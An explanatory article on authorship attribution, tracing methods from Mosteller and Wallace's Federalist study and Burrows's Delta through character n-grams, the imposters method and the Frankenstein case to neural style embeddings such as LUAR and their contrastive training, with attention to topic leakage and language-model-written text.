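# Authorship attribution when language models write: style embeddings compared with classical stylometry

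## What authorship attribution is and what language models change

Authorship attribution means working out who wrote a text from the writing itself. Literary scholars use it on plays and essays of doubtful origin, and courts use it too. *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness* (Coulthard, 2004) lists suicide notes, anonymous letters, text messages, police records of confessions and student essays among the texts that linguists have examined in disputes. The oldest methods belong to stylometry, the measurement of writing style. Classical stylometry counts words, characters and grammatical features, while newer methods use neural networks to turn a text into a list of numbers meant to capture its style. Researchers developed most of these methods on texts written by people, but language models now generate text and rewrite what people have written.

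### The tasks

In the strict sense, attribution means choosing an author from a set of candidates, which can be closed or open. A teacher who finds an unsigned essay and knows that one of twenty-five pupils wrote it has a closed set, and can choose the pupil whose writing matches best. A company that compares an anonymous threatening letter with emails from six former employees has an open set, because someone else may have written the letter. This is harder, because the company must also decide whether the best match is close enough or the answer is "none of these".

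Authorship verification means determining whether the same person wrote two texts. For example, a family might compare an odd message from a relative's phone with the relative's old messages to check whether the relative wrote it.

Authorship retrieval ranks a large pool of texts by how likely each is to share an author with a given text. A forum moderator could use it to search a hundred thousand accounts for a banned user suspected of returning under a new name. Authorship profiling infers characteristics of the writer, such as age, gender or native language, rather than the writer's identity. A detective with a ransom note and no suspects could use it.

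### Idiolect

All of these tasks rest on the assumption that people have fairly stable writing habits, many of them unconscious, and that these habits differ from person to person. Linguists call one person's version of a language an idiolect. Coulthard holds a strong version of the assumption, that every native speaker has a distinct idiolect and that it will show up in texts as distinctive choices.

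Unconscious habits matter because conscious ones are easy to copy. A forger can quickly pick up a writer's pet phrases. It is much harder to match how often the writer uses "upon" rather than "on" over three thousand words, since even the writer probably doesn't know the rate.

The assumption is less well founded than its popularity suggests. In *Identifying idiolect in forensic authorship attribution*, Johnson and Wright acknowledge that linguists have found it hard to support the theory with evidence, and they report a growing worry that idiolect is too abstract to be of practical use. In *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*, Nini (2023) starts from the premise that no adequate theory yet explains how or why such individuality exists.

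Much practical work can rely on a weaker claim than that everyone writes uniquely, though. An investigator choosing between two candidates only needs their writing to differ more from one person to the other than it varies between texts by the same person. Retrieving an author from a huge pool requires a much stronger claim.

### The Federalist Papers

The founding case of statistical attribution, the dispute over 12 of the *Federalist* essays, had only two serious candidates, Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. They and John Jay published the essays anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Of the 77 essays that appeared in newspapers, historians generally give five to Jay, 43 to Hamilton and 14 to Madison, and treat three as joint work, which leaves the 12 in dispute. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, suggest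 that both men were slow to claim their essays because the arguments sometimes clashed with positions they took later. The lists attributed to Hamilton came out after his death.

Hamilton and Madison wrote very much alike. In 1941 Mosteller and a colleague, Frederick Williams, counted sentence lengths in the undisputed Federalist essays and found that Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59, too close to tell them apart. The historian Douglass Adair later pointed out that Hamilton tended to write "while" and Madison "whilst". Mosteller and Wallace looked for more words of this kind, and the best they found was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

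They distrusted words like "war", because both men's rates for it ranged from zero to at least 14 per thousand words, depending on the essay's topic. Function words, which are grammatical words such as "the", "of", "by" and "to", were a safer choice because people need them whatever they are discussing.

Mosteller and Wallace also took a precaution that, they noted, few others took. In a preliminary analysis, they chose and weighted their words using about half of the essays of known authorship, then tested them on the other half. Researchers now call these halves training data and test data. On the first half, the two authors' average scores lay 6.9 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is the typical scatter among one author's essays). On the second half, the gap shrank to 4.5. Some shrinkage is expected, because anyone who picks the best-looking few words from a long list will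 pick some that looked good by luck. The figure for "upon" rose from 3.3 to 3.8, while the figure for the words that Mosteller and Wallace had most suspected of depending on topic fell from 1.3 to 0.3.

For the main analysis they used 30 words and Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs on evidence:

final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis about authorship than under its rival. They illustrate it with the word "also". Suppose Hamilton uses it 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, and an essay of 2,000 words contains it four times. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare events, gives that count a probability of 0.00158 if Hamilton is the author and 0.0153 if Madison is. The count favours Madison by about ten to one, so a reader who began undecided should now think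 Madison about ten times as likely as Hamilton. A historian who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour Hamilton, at about 100 to 1. When words occur independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so thirty words that each modestly favour the same author can together produce overwhelming odds.

Mosteller and Wallace found that the odds favored Madison for all 12 disputed essays. The weakest odds were 80 to 1 for No. 55, after they scaled down the odds to correct for known exaggerations in the method. The next weakest were 800 to 1 for No. 56. To their surprise, a handful of very common words ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") contributed more than "upon" or any of the rarer markers.

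They were right not to take their largest odds at face value, because the model did not account for a blunder in the calculation or heavy rewriting by Madison of Hamilton's drafts. Given these possibilities, they thought even odds of thousands to one might be a bit extreme. Editing also affects the odds. The newspaper version of No. 58 contains an "upon" that a later book edition dropped, and restoring it cuts the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16. Researchers have continued to test new methods on these essays.

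### Vectors, distances and scores

Most later methods first turn each text into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. For example, an essay that uses "upon" 3 times and "by" 7 times per thousand words has the vector (3, 7). Another essay, with no "upon" and 11 uses of "by", has the vector (0, 11). If the two vectors are plotted as points, the straight-line distance between them is 5. A smaller distance means the essays use these two words at more similar rates.

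A common alternative is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and ignores their length. It equals 1 when the directions match, and here it is about 0.92. Vectors used in practice contain more numbers. One of the simplest representations in the Style Text Embedding Benchmark (*STEB*; Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) counts 390 function words and 69 phrases such as "instead of", which makes 459 numbers per text. An embedding, the list of numbers that a neural network produces, is also a vector, but nobody decides in advance what each number stands for.

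Researchers test a method on data where they already know the answers. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It suits closed sets with similar numbers of texts per author, but it is misleading when one answer is far more common than the others. If people wrote 95 of 100 essays and a language model wrote the rest, a program that labels every essay "human" has 95% accuracy but misses all five of the model's essays.

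Researchers usually evaluate verification methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a higher similarity score to a randomly chosen pair of texts by the same author than to a randomly chosen pair by different authors. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. AUROC makes it easy to compare methods because it doesn't require a cut-off for how similar is similar enough, though a court or a university will eventually need one.

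The usual score for retrieval is mean reciprocal rank. Each query's value is 1 divided by the position of the first correct text in the ranked list, and the score is the average of these values over all queries. If the first correct texts in three searches come 1st, 2nd and 10th, the values are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the mean is about 0.53. The score depends mostly on how often the right text is at or near the very top, since moving it from 50th place to 10th adds only 0.08 to a query's value.

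### Style and topic

A high score on any of these measures can still be misleading, because each person tends to write about the same topics repeatedly. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) point out in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* that a network trained to tell whether two texts share an author may encode content as well as style. If one writer in a test posts about heart disease and another about trout, a program that counts the words "artery" and "trout" will sort their posts almost perfectly without measuring style. Those counts won't help it recognise the second writer's letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. This problem, in which a method appears to recognise authors but is using what they write about, is called topic leakage.

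Topic can have a large effect on verification scores. Rivera Soto and colleagues report scores for easy, medium and hard pairs of texts, graded by how much the topic helps. STAR, a neural network trained on the writing of social media users, reaches an AUROC of 0.88 on the easy pairs and 0.76 on the medium ones. On the hard pairs, where topic is no help, it scores 0.58, not far above guessing. One should therefore check the topics of the test texts before trusting a reported score.

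Deleting the topical words only partly solves the problem. Mosteller and Wallace found pronouns and auxiliary verbs "dangerously contextual" and warned against taking even the other function words for granted. A memoir is full of "I" and "was", whoever writes it. People also change their style when they change topic. *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style* (Wegmann, Aggazzotti et al., 2026) gives the example of a person who talks more casually about American football than about ballroom dance, while some underlying features of that person's language stay the same.

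Researchers disagree about what style is. Wegmann and Nguyen (2021), in *Does It Capture STEL?*, told their survey participants that style concerns how something is said, not what is said. Some linguists doubt that anyone can separate the two so cleanly. Computer scientists sometimes use the word much more loosely. *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin et al., 2022) applies it to almost any attribute of a text, including sentiment and topic, which would make the trout-counting program a measure of style.

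Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues propose a compromise as a working definition of style. They define it as distinctive patterns in the language of a person, social group, genre, period or other subject of study, and say these patterns "should not chiefly measure, but can correlate with, semantic meaning". Attribution is concerned with the individual's style, but the same text also reflects its genre and the writer's background, and a method can pick up any of these.

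### What language models change

Mosteller and Wallace never had to consider that neither Hamilton nor Madison wrote No. 55. An investigator today often does have to consider something of the sort. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, a survey of the field, divide the resulting problems into four, which amount to these questions:

1. Which human wrote this text?
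2. Did a human or a language model write it?
3. If a model wrote it, which model?
4. What if a human and a model both had a hand in it?

Huang and colleagues file all four under authorship attribution, a wider use of the term than choosing among candidates.

Readers are poor at telling human from machine writing, though it looks like the easiest of these tasks because there are only two possible answers. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which untrained people did no better than chance at spotting text from GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020 that is much less capable than current models. Identifying which model wrote a text is closer to classical attribution, with models as the candidates. Differences in design, training and generation settings all subtly affect the output. Researchers commonly put all human writers in one category, so a test might have six models and one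 "human". That keeps the problem manageable, but many of the resulting datasets can't show which human wrote something because they don't record individual authors.

Texts with mixed authorship are the hardest to classify, and they are probably very common. A person drafts an email and a model polishes it, or a model drafts and the person edits. Some researchers class any text that a model has touched as machine-written. Others add a third category for mixed texts, or try to find where the human's writing stops and the model's starts. If a student writes an essay and has a model tidy the grammar, the essay counts as machine-written under the first convention but as mixed if there is a third category.

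Language models make even the old question of which human wrote a text harder to answer. A writer can have a model rewrite a text to hide their own habits or imitate someone else's, so the text is no longer direct evidence of an idiolect. Samples of a suspect's known writing may also have passed through a model. For datasets of human writing, Huang and colleagues recommend texts from before the models came into wide use, and mention the releases of GPT-3 (June 2020) and ChatGPT (November 2022) as markers. This is sensible advice for building a benchmark, but an investigator can't follow it if all of the suspect's known writing is more recent.

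Language models are also unstable as candidate authors. Mosteller and Wallace could tell Hamilton from Madison in essays that spanned a quarter of a century, but a company can change how its model writes with the next update. Anyone who wants to recognise that model then has to collect new samples and start again.

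## How classical stylometry measures style

Mosteller and Wallace chose words that would distinguish two particular writers. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows published Burrows's Delta, a procedure that works with any number of candidates and selects words by a simple rule. It is still one of the most widely used methods for literary texts, and many other methods share its steps.

### Burrows's Delta

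A researcher using Delta collects texts by each candidate, which together form the corpus, and then takes five steps:

1. List the most frequent words in the corpus, usually between 100 and 2,000 of them.
2. Calculate how often each word occurs per thousand words in each candidate's writing and in the disputed text.
3. Standardise these rates, to put very common and less common words on the same scale.
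4. Measure the distance between the disputed text and each candidate.
5. Name the nearest candidate as the likeliest author.

Function words fill the top of any list of a corpus's most frequent words, so researchers don't have to pick them by hand. Longer lists also include ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Standardising matters because an extra two uses of "the" per thousand words mean very little, while an extra two uses of "upon" could settle the case. The z-score allows for this by expressing each rate as a number of standard deviations above or below the corpus average:

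z = (rate in the text − mean rate in the corpus) / standard deviation in the corpus

Delta is the average gap between two texts' z-scores, ignoring plus and minus signs:

Delta = (1/n) × Σ |z₁ − z₂|

Here n is the number of words on the list, and Σ means adding up the gaps for all of them.

The following example is invented and uses only three words. Rates are per thousand words, with z-scores in brackets.

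| | "the" | "upon" | "whilst" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus mean | 60 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Corpus standard deviation | 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Author A | 66 (1.0) | 2.6 (2.0) | 0.1 (−1.0) |
| Author B | 57 (−0.5) | 0.2 (−1.0) | 0.9 (1.0) |
| Disputed text | 58.8 (−0.2) | 0.4 (−0.75) | 0.8 (0.75) |

The gaps between the disputed text and author A are 1.2, 2.75 and 1.75, so Delta is 5.7 / 3 = 1.9. For author B they are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives a Delta of about 0.27, so B is a much better match. With the raw rates, "the" would have accounted for 7.2 of the total difference of 10.1 from author A, and the other two words together for only 2.9.

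Anyone can check which words produced a result like this. "Upon" contributes 2.75 of the 5.7, nearly half, because it is more than six times as frequent in author A's writing as in the disputed text. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) calculates such contributions for several versions of Delta and uses them to compare Tolstoy with Dostoevsky. When the paper counts runs of three to five words instead of single words, the distinctive phrases include ones meaning "years ago" and "in a frame of mind" for Tolstoy, and combinations with "somehow" and "some sort of" for Dostoevsky. A literary scholar can go back to the novels and judge whether such differences make sense.

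The contributions also depend on the rest of the corpus, because the other texts affect the standard deviations. If the standard deviation for "upon" were 1.6 instead of 0.8, its contribution in the example would halve, even with no change to author A's texts or the disputed text. Pronin and Kazartsev therefore suggest that limiting the corpus to the authors being compared, or to one period or genre, may help. Small changes to the length of the word list seem to matter less. Pronin and Kazartsev shortened a list from 3,000 words to 2,800, and 29 of the 30 words that contributed most to the Delta between Tolstoy and Dostoevsky stayed the same.

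The length of a frequent-word list affects which aspects of style it measures. The Computational Stylistics Group describes an experiment in which Ochab took the sequence of parts of speech in Anne Brontë's *Agnes Grey* and filled each position with a random word of the same class from Thackeray. The result was nonsense with Brontë's grammar and Thackeray's vocabulary. It was closer to Brontë's novels when compared using a short word list, and closer to Thackeray's using a long one. The most common words apparently reflect an author's grammar to a large extent, even though Delta doesn't use word order.

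### Cosine Delta

Jannidis and colleagues (2015), in *Improving Burrows' Delta*, credit Smith and Aldridge with an important change to the method. In 2011 those two kept the z-scores but replaced the average gap with cosine similarity:

Cosine Delta = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists of z-scores

Cosine Delta ranges from 0, when the lists point in the same direction, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. In the invented example, it is about 1.93 for author A and 0.01 for author B. B's score is close to zero because B and the disputed text depart from the corpus average in the same directions and in similar proportions. B departs further than the disputed text does, but that doesn't affect Cosine Delta.

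Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, found that the decisive improvement to Delta came from scaling every text's list of z-scores to the same length, which Cosine Delta does automatically. They conclude that the pattern of words an author over- and underuses identifies the author, and that the size of the deviations matters less. *Outliers or Key Profiles?* (2016) reports that other versions of Delta typically get worse when the word list grows very long, but Cosine Delta does not.

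Its result can also be explained word by word, although the arithmetic differs. Each word contributes the product of its scaled z-scores in the two texts. If the word is unusually common in both texts, or unusually rare in both, the product is positive and brings them closer. If it is unusually common in one and unusually rare in the other, the product is negative and pushes them apart.

### Character n-grams and support vector machines

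Stylometry can also count character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters, including spaces and punctuation. The phrase "upon a" contains four character trigrams: "upo", "pon", "on " and "n a". Trigrams capture function words, word endings, punctuation habits and spellings such as "organisation" with an "s", as well as pieces of topical words.

Wang's survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023, revised 2026) reports that runs of two or three characters were the best single type of feature when Grieve compared 39 types on forty newspaper columnists. Character runs also work well on text with many errors. The Computational Stylistics Group describes a test in which Eder replaced random letters in English novels to imitate bad scanning. With runs of four characters, attribution became less accurate only once about 40% of the characters were wrong.

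Some trigrams are more useful than others. Sapkota and colleagues, whose work Wang summarises, sorted them by position and tested them on newspaper articles whose topics differed between training and test. They kept only trigrams at the edges of words and trigrams with punctuation, discarding those that were whole words, came from the middle of a word or ran from one word into the next. Accuracy rose slightly, from 55.6% to 57.0%, with about a third fewer features.

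Researchers often weight n-grams by TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It multiplies a feature's rate in a text by a number that is larger for features found in few texts:

weight = rate in the text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the feature)

In a corpus of 1,000 texts, TF-IDF multiplies a trigram's frequency by log(1), which is zero, if the trigram appears in every text, and by log(10), about 2.3, if it appears in 100. Software usually adjusts the formula so that features found in every text keep some weight. TF-IDF is a standard and competitive choice for character n-grams. Applied to whole words, it favours topical words like "trout", and Wang says that version is seldom useful for stylometry.

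The weighted counts then usually go to a linear support vector machine (SVM), a program that learns from texts of known authorship how to separate the candidates. If each text is a point on a graph and two authors' texts form two groups, the SVM chooses the straight line between the groups that leaves the widest gap to the nearest texts on either side. If the groups overlap, it accepts some texts on the wrong side of the line at a penalty. With thousands of features, the line becomes a surface in thousands of dimensions. To classify a new text, the program multiplies each feature by its learned weight, adds the results and checks whether the total is above or below a cut-off. For more than two candidates, it can compare every pair and choose the candidate with the most wins.

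Delta gives every word on its list equal weight. An SVM can learn that "upon" separates the candidates and "by" doesn't, and a researcher can inspect its weights. But it will learn any difference that separates the training texts, including topic. If only one candidate wrote about fishing, the three-letter sequence "tro", from "trout", may get a large weight.

### The General Imposters method

Delta always produces a nearest candidate, even when the real author isn't in the corpus. The Computational Stylistics Group shows this by testing *The Picture of Dorian Gray* against a corpus that contains none of Oscar Wilde's other works. Ordinary Delta ranked Thomas Hardy first. Eder's modified version, which repeated the comparison 1,000 times with word lists of random length, split the attribution between John Galsworthy (54.2%), Hardy (34.8%) and Charlotte Brontë (11%). A researcher can at least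 tell from this disagreement that something is wrong.

The same risk exists in real authorship disputes. In *Automatic Authorship Attribution in the work of Tirso de Molina*, Cavadas Docampo and Gamallo (2023) compared five Spanish plays of doubtful authorship with twelve plays by four playwrights. They name Andrés de Claramonte as the most likely author of *El burlador de Sevilla*, the source of the Don Juan legend. This is evidence for Claramonte over Tirso and the other two candidates, but it doesn't rule out a playwright outside the comparison.

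The General Imposters method, which grew out of work by Koppel and Winter in 2014, is used for verification, which means testing whether a particular candidate wrote a text. The researcher gathers texts by the candidate and decoy texts by other people, the imposters. In each round, the computer picks a random subset of the features (often half) and a random subset of the decoys, then checks whether the disputed text is closer to one of the candidate's texts or to a decoy. After perhaps 100 rounds, the score is the share of rounds the candidate won. Sampling the features favors a broad resemblance, which will survive most draws, over one that rests on two or three odd words and disappears whenever the draw leaves them out.

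Researchers calibrate the scores on texts of known authorship, because a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the candidate wrote the text. They find a score above which the candidate is usually the author and a lower one below which the candidate usually is not. They treat scores in between as undecided.

The choice of decoys can decide the result. If the candidate's texts are letters and the decoys are novels, an anonymous letter will probably look like the candidate's, whoever wrote it. Wang describes a refinement by Potha and Stamatatos, who chose the decoys most similar to the candidate's texts and scored each round by rank instead of win or loss. On a Greek test set with mixed genres, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84, but on an English set it fell slightly.

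The imposters method is also not reliably better than simpler ones. In 2019 PAN, a long-running series of authorship competitions, tested methods on fan fiction. The known and disputed texts were set in different fictional worlds, and the true author could be missing from the candidates. The organisers' imposters program scored 0.395 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding an author's texts without crediting that author with other people's. Their simpler support vector machine (SVM) scored 0.545.

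### The authorship of *Frankenstein*

*Frankenstein* appeared anonymously in 1818, and some readers, including Walter Scott, suspected that Mary Shelley's husband Percy had written it. Scholars overwhelmingly credit her, but a few writers still argue for him. The surviving manuscript shows that he contributed at least 4,000 to 5,000 of its 72,000 words. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (Suddaby and Ross, 2026) tested the question with Delta, an SVM and the imposters method, using works by both Shelleys and seven other authors.

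Every method pointed to Mary Shelley as the author of *Frankenstein*. With 200 frequent words, the Delta between *Frankenstein* and her other novels was 0.642, compared with 0.840 for her father, William Godwin, and 0.938 for Percy's novels. The SVM classified the novel as hers in all 116 variations that Suddaby and Ross tried. In the imposters test, she scored 1, Godwin 0.07 or less and Percy 0.

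Delta's results deserve more weight than the SVM's. Suddaby and Ross checked their methods by removing each text of known authorship in turn and attributing it as if it were anonymous. Delta was right 96% of the time, and its only mistake was to give one of Thomas Love Peacock's novels to Scott. The SVM was right 79% of the time, and it gave both of Percy's novels to Mary. It would probably have chosen her even if Percy had written *Frankenstein*, so its 116 votes are weak evidence. Suddaby and Ross also give the SVM less weight, and suggest that it favoured Mary because the corpus contains six of her novels.

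The word list printed with the study includes "im", "ive" and "stuff", which look more like modern informal writing than fiction from around 1818. If the 200-word test used that list, its figure of 0.642 comes from a poorer selection of words than the description implies. The test with 1,000 character trigrams avoids this problem and ranks the main candidates in the same order: 0.768 for Mary, 0.900 for Godwin and 1.095 for Percy.

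The evidence for Percy's style is limited, since it comes from two novels he wrote in his teens, but the imposters method correctly attributed both to him. The study is good evidence that he did not write the novel as a whole. It is weak evidence of how much he revised, because a few thousand words of his would barely change the averages for a text of that length.

### How much text is enough

These methods use counts, which are more reliable in long texts such as novels. A word that an author uses on average once per thousand words will be missing from more than a third of 1,000-word texts by chance, but from almost no 10,000-word texts.

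Eder measured the effect of sample length in 2015 by drawing random words from 63 English novels to make samples of 500 to 20,000 words, then attributing each sample with Delta. The Computational Stylistics Group reports that results were poor below 5,000 words and "simply disastrous" below 3,000. At 1,000 words, more than 60% of the attributions were wrong. Wang reports that Eder's minimum sample length for Latin prose is about 2,500 words.

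Eder later found that no single minimum sample length works for every novel. In *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* (Eder, 2017), fewer than 2,000 words were enough for novels with a clear authorial signal. For others, 20,000 words were too few, and some novels were never attributed correctly at any length. Researchers can determine how many words a novel needs only if they already know its author, so they can't determine the minimum for an anonymous novel.

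Practitioners also work with shorter samples. Hoover, replying to Evans in the online discussion *Question on sample size* (2018), said that 3,000 words "isn't magic" and reported good results with 500 or even fewer. Hoover added that when he tried the *Federalist* essays, the disputed No. 55 was almost always attributed to Hamilton. Mosteller and Wallace had favoured Madison for that essay, but with their weakest odds.

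Accuracy also depends on the amount of known writing. *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks* (2014) tests a method that records which function words tend to occur near each other. With two candidates and 20,000 words of known writing from each, accuracy rose from 81.2% for disputed texts of 1,000 words to 96.9% for those of 30,000. With only 5,000 words of known writing, results were acceptable only for two candidates and disputed texts of at least 10,000 words.

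Plenty of known writing can partly make up for a very short disputed text. Wang cites an experiment on single tweets by 50 authors, where guessing would be right 2% of the time. A method based mainly on character and word n-grams reached 50.7% accuracy with 50 known tweets per author and 71.2% with 1,000. Attribution also gets harder with more candidates. In a test by Luyckx and Daelemans, character trigrams identified the author about 80% of the time with two candidates and 11% with 145.

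### Genre, period and topic

Adding more text to an author's profile doesn't help if it differs too much from the rest. Suddaby and Ross left Percy Shelley's essays out of his profile because the essays differed so much from his novels that including them made attribution less accurate. They kept his poetry in a separate profile for a similar reason.

Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues measured the effect of changing topic or genre by having 21 students write in six genres on six topics. According to Wang, attribution was 94% accurate when the test texts were on a new topic and 82% when they were in a new genre. A larger change of register, the variety of language that suits a situation, can make these methods fail. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on nine authors' writing in classical Chinese and tested them on the same authors' vernacular Chinese, where their accuracy was close to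 chance.

Writers' styles change with age, and the language changes too. When Pronin and Kazartsev mapped 639 Russian works from the eighteenth century to the twenty-first, the texts tended to group by period. Cafiero and colleagues followed six nineteenth-century French novelists. Wang reports that the average probability an SVM gave to the true author fell from 0.949 for works published within a year of each other to 0.811 for works published fifteen years apart. The decline is modest, and disputed texts are often less than fifteen years apart from the known ones.

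Features that researchers commonly treat as independent of topic can still reveal it. In *Investigating topic influence in authorship attribution*, Mikros and Argiri (2007) collected 200 Greek newspaper articles by two writers, with 50 on culture and 50 on politics from each. They measured features such as sentence length, word length, letter frequencies and the ten most frequent function words. Using these features, they identified each article's author with 96% accuracy and its topic with 79.5% accuracy, where guessing the topic would give 50%.

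Four of the ten function words, meaning roughly "to", "will", "don't" and "that", varied with topic as well as author. Only the word for "and" distinguished the authors without varying with topic. Average sentence length was about the same for both topics, but one author wrote longer sentences than the other on culture and shorter ones on politics. An investigator who knew only their cultural articles would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the sentence length of an anonymous political one.

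Mikros and Argiri then kept only the 22 features that varied with author and not with topic. Accuracy in identifying the author fell only slightly, to 93%, while accuracy in identifying the topic fell to 49%, no better than guessing. This suggests that the writers' styles differed independently of topic. However, they chose these features using the same 200 articles they tested them on, without the separate test half that Mosteller and Wallace had insisted on. The features would probably separate author from topic less cleanly in new articles.

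## How neural networks learn style embeddings

Mikros and Argiri had a list of features, so they could check each one for signs of topic. A neural network has no such list, because training determines what it measures. Researchers choose the texts it learns from and define what counts as a good result. The network can still pick up on topic, and the main way to prevent this is to choose better examples.

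### From a text to a vector

The network first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Whilst" might be a single token or two, such as "wh" and "ilst". Each token starts with a vector that depends only on the token and its position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. RoBERTa-base, a 2019 network that several style embeddings build on, has 12 layers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token's vector with a weighted average of information from the whole text. By the last layer, the vector for "upon" can reflect whether the word opens a sentence or follows "depends".

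RoBERTa-base produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token, so a 300-token email yields 300 vectors. Pooling combines them into one. The simplest version, mean pooling, averages them position by position. If a text had three tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4), its embedding would be (2, 2).

Counting words is a special case of mean pooling. If every "upon" had the value 1 and every other token 0, the average would be the rate of "upon", which Mosteller and Wallace measured. Because a network's token vectors also reflect context, their average can in principle capture habits that a word count misses, such as how often a writer opens a sentence with "and".

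Researchers then compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Interpreting a score requires knowing the typical scores for texts by the same author and by different authors. *PersonalBench* (2026), a study of how closely language models imitate individual writers, compared blog posts using LUAR, a style embedding from *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021). The average similarity was 0.756 for posts by the same author and 0.626 for posts by different authors. A similarity of 0.63 between two of these posts is therefore no evidence of shared authorship, though it might look high to someone who expects unrelated texts to score zero.

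### Long texts

Many of these networks accept at most 512 tokens at a time, fewer than 400 words of ordinary English. One way to handle a longer text is to keep only the beginning. For *STEB*, Rivera Soto and colleagues instead split long texts into chunks at sentence boundaries, embed each chunk and average the embeddings. This uses all of the text, but if different people wrote different parts, such as a chapter by Hamilton and a chapter by Madison, the average would not represent either writer's style.

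Cutting every text off at a fixed length instead of averaging chunks can change which model looks best. When Rivera Soto and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison on Dutch, Greek and Spanish texts, the multilingual model MSR came first with the cut-off texts, but StyleDistance and CISR did best with averaged chunks.

Combining several texts by one author also helps, for the same reason that word counts are more reliable in long texts. In *PersonalBench*, LUAR's AUROC rose from 0.76 with single blog posts to 0.96 with five posts combined.

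LUAR combines an author's texts in a more elaborate way than averaging them. During training, it takes 32 consecutive tokens from each of up to 16 documents by one author and pools each excerpt into a vector of 768 numbers. It then applies attention again, this time across the excerpts, keeps the largest value in each position, and compresses the result to 512 numbers. Keeping the largest value can preserve a habit that shows up strongly in one excerpt, which an average would dilute.

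### Contrastive training

Most style embedding networks learn to place texts by the same author close together through contrastive training, which adjusts the network until the embeddings of texts that belong together are more similar than those of texts that don't.

LUAR's training program picks 128 authors at random and takes two collections of texts from each, which makes a batch of 256. Each collection in turn serves as the anchor. The other collection by the same author is the positive, and the remaining 254 are negatives. The program then calculates a loss, a number that is low when the positive is much closer to the anchor than the negatives are:

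loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and the positive, and s⁻ is the similarity between the anchor and a negative. The sum covers all the negatives, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The temperature, τ, controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Some versions of the formula leave the positive out of the denominator.

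Suppose an anchor has similarities of 0.6 to its positive and 0.5 and 0.2 to two negatives, and the temperature is 0.1. The three exponentials are 403.4, 148.4 and 7.4. The fraction is 403.4 / 559.2, or 0.72, and the loss is 0.33. If training raises the similarity to the positive to 0.7 and lowers the similarity to the first negative to 0.4, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to about 0.05.

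The negative at 0.5 adds twenty times as much to the sum as the one at 0.2, so training mostly pushes away the texts that are hardest to distinguish from the anchor author's writing. A lower temperature strengthens this effect. At 0.01, the value used for LUAR, the loss in the example would be almost zero, and only examples with a negative closer in similarity to the positive would change the network much.

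After each batch, the training program calculates how small changes to the network's millions of weights would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Unlike an SVM, which learns to separate particular candidates, the trained network can also embed texts by people who were not in the training data.

CISR and StyleDistance use a simpler formula, the triplet loss, with one positive and one negative per anchor:

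loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + margin)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings. With a margin of 0.5, as in CISR, distances of 0.3 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative give a loss of 0.2. The loss is zero when the negative is at least 0.5 further away than the positive.

### How training pairs decide what the network learns

Both formulas reward the network for picking up anything that the anchor shares with the positive but not with the negatives. Neither has a term for style, so what the network picks up depends on the texts.

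| Model | Starting network | Training texts | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | SBERT | Comments by 1 million Reddit users | Telling an author from other authors in general |
| STAR | RoBERTa-large | 4.5 million texts by about 70,000 authors of books, blogs, tweets and Reddit posts | Telling an author from other authors in general |
| CISR | RoBERTa-base | 210,000 triplets of Reddit posts | Telling an author from someone in the same conversation |
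| StyleDistance | RoBERTa-base | CISR's triplets and about 320,000 synthetic ones, in equal shares | For the synthetic half, telling sentences with a feature of style from sentences without it |
| LISA | T5 encoder | 10,000 Reddit posts with descriptions by GPT-3 | Predicting the descriptions |
| MSR | XLM-RoBERTa-large | Texts by more than 4.5 million authors in 36 languages | Telling an author from others while some content words are hidden |

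LUAR and STAR learn from pairs defined by author alone. Reddit's forums are divided by subject, so a random negative will usually be about a different subject from the anchor. If the anchor and positive are both about trout, the model can quickly lower the loss by relying on the word "trout". *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), which examines LUAR, points out that training on many authors favours features that stay constant across a person's texts, but these features are not guaranteed to be purely stylistic.

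LUAR has two widely used versions that differ in their training data. LUAR-MUD was trained on a dataset of a million Reddit users, according to Hugging Face's *LUAR-MUD* page, and LUAR-CRUD was trained on comments from five million users, according to PromptLayer's *LUAR-CRUD* page.

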